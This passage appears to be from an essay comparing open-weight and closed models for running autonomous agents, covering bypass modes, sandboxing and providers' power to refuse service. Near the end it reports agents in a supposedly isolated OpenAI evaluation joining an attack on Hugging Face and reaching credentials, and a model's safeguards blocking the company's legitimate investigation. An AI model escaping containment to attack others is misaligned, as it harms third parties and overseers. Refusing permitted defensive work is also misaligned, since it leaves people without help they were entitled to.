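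People who run agents on local models could plausibly be more or less careful than those who use closed ones. Setting up a local model takes some technical skill, and people who have it may be more likely to use containers. But experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often than beginners do, so skill doesn't always lead to more confirmations. Local users also don't pay per token, so they have one less reason to avoid leaving an agent running.

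Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because a Claude Code user in bypass mode has deliberately turned off the checks, while an OpenCode user may be running without them by default. A better study would give people the same harness, randomly assign them an open-weight or closed model, and record how they respond to a dangerous command. That would show whether the model changes people's behavior, but not whether careless people are more likely to choose open-weight models.

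### The case for each side

The best argument against open weights is that they remove the only outside party that can see an agent's requests and refuse to answer them. Providers rarely use this power against careless customers, but they could start at any time. Anthropic, for example, could refuse to serve bypass sessions that run outside a container. Nobody can do this to people who have already downloaded a model, even if their agents keep causing accidents.

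Outsiders would still have some influence. The makers of OpenCode could change its default in the next release, which would also help people who use local models. GitHub can close an agent's account, and Railway's 48-hour delay protects a database from any model. But none of them can stop a particular person's agent everywhere, and a user can change the harness or keep an old version.

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed providers sell much the same unattended operation through settings such as bypass mode and full access. Customers of closed providers send their private files to another company and often get no more supervision. A local model keeps those files on the user's own hardware. It can also run offline, which a closed model can't, and an offline agent can't email a stranger or read a malicious web page.

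This argument is strong for people who isolate their agents. But the hobbyist's agent needs her email and her card, so she would have to reconnect it before it could do its job. Even offline, it could delete her photos. Running the weights locally doesn't put the agent in a sandbox, and careless people are the most likely not to set one up.

Closed providers can also fail the people they are supposed to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in a cybersecurity evaluation meant to be isolated. Wang and colleagues write that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and reached internal data and login credentials. No attacker had directed them. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work. The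 company used an open-weight model instead.
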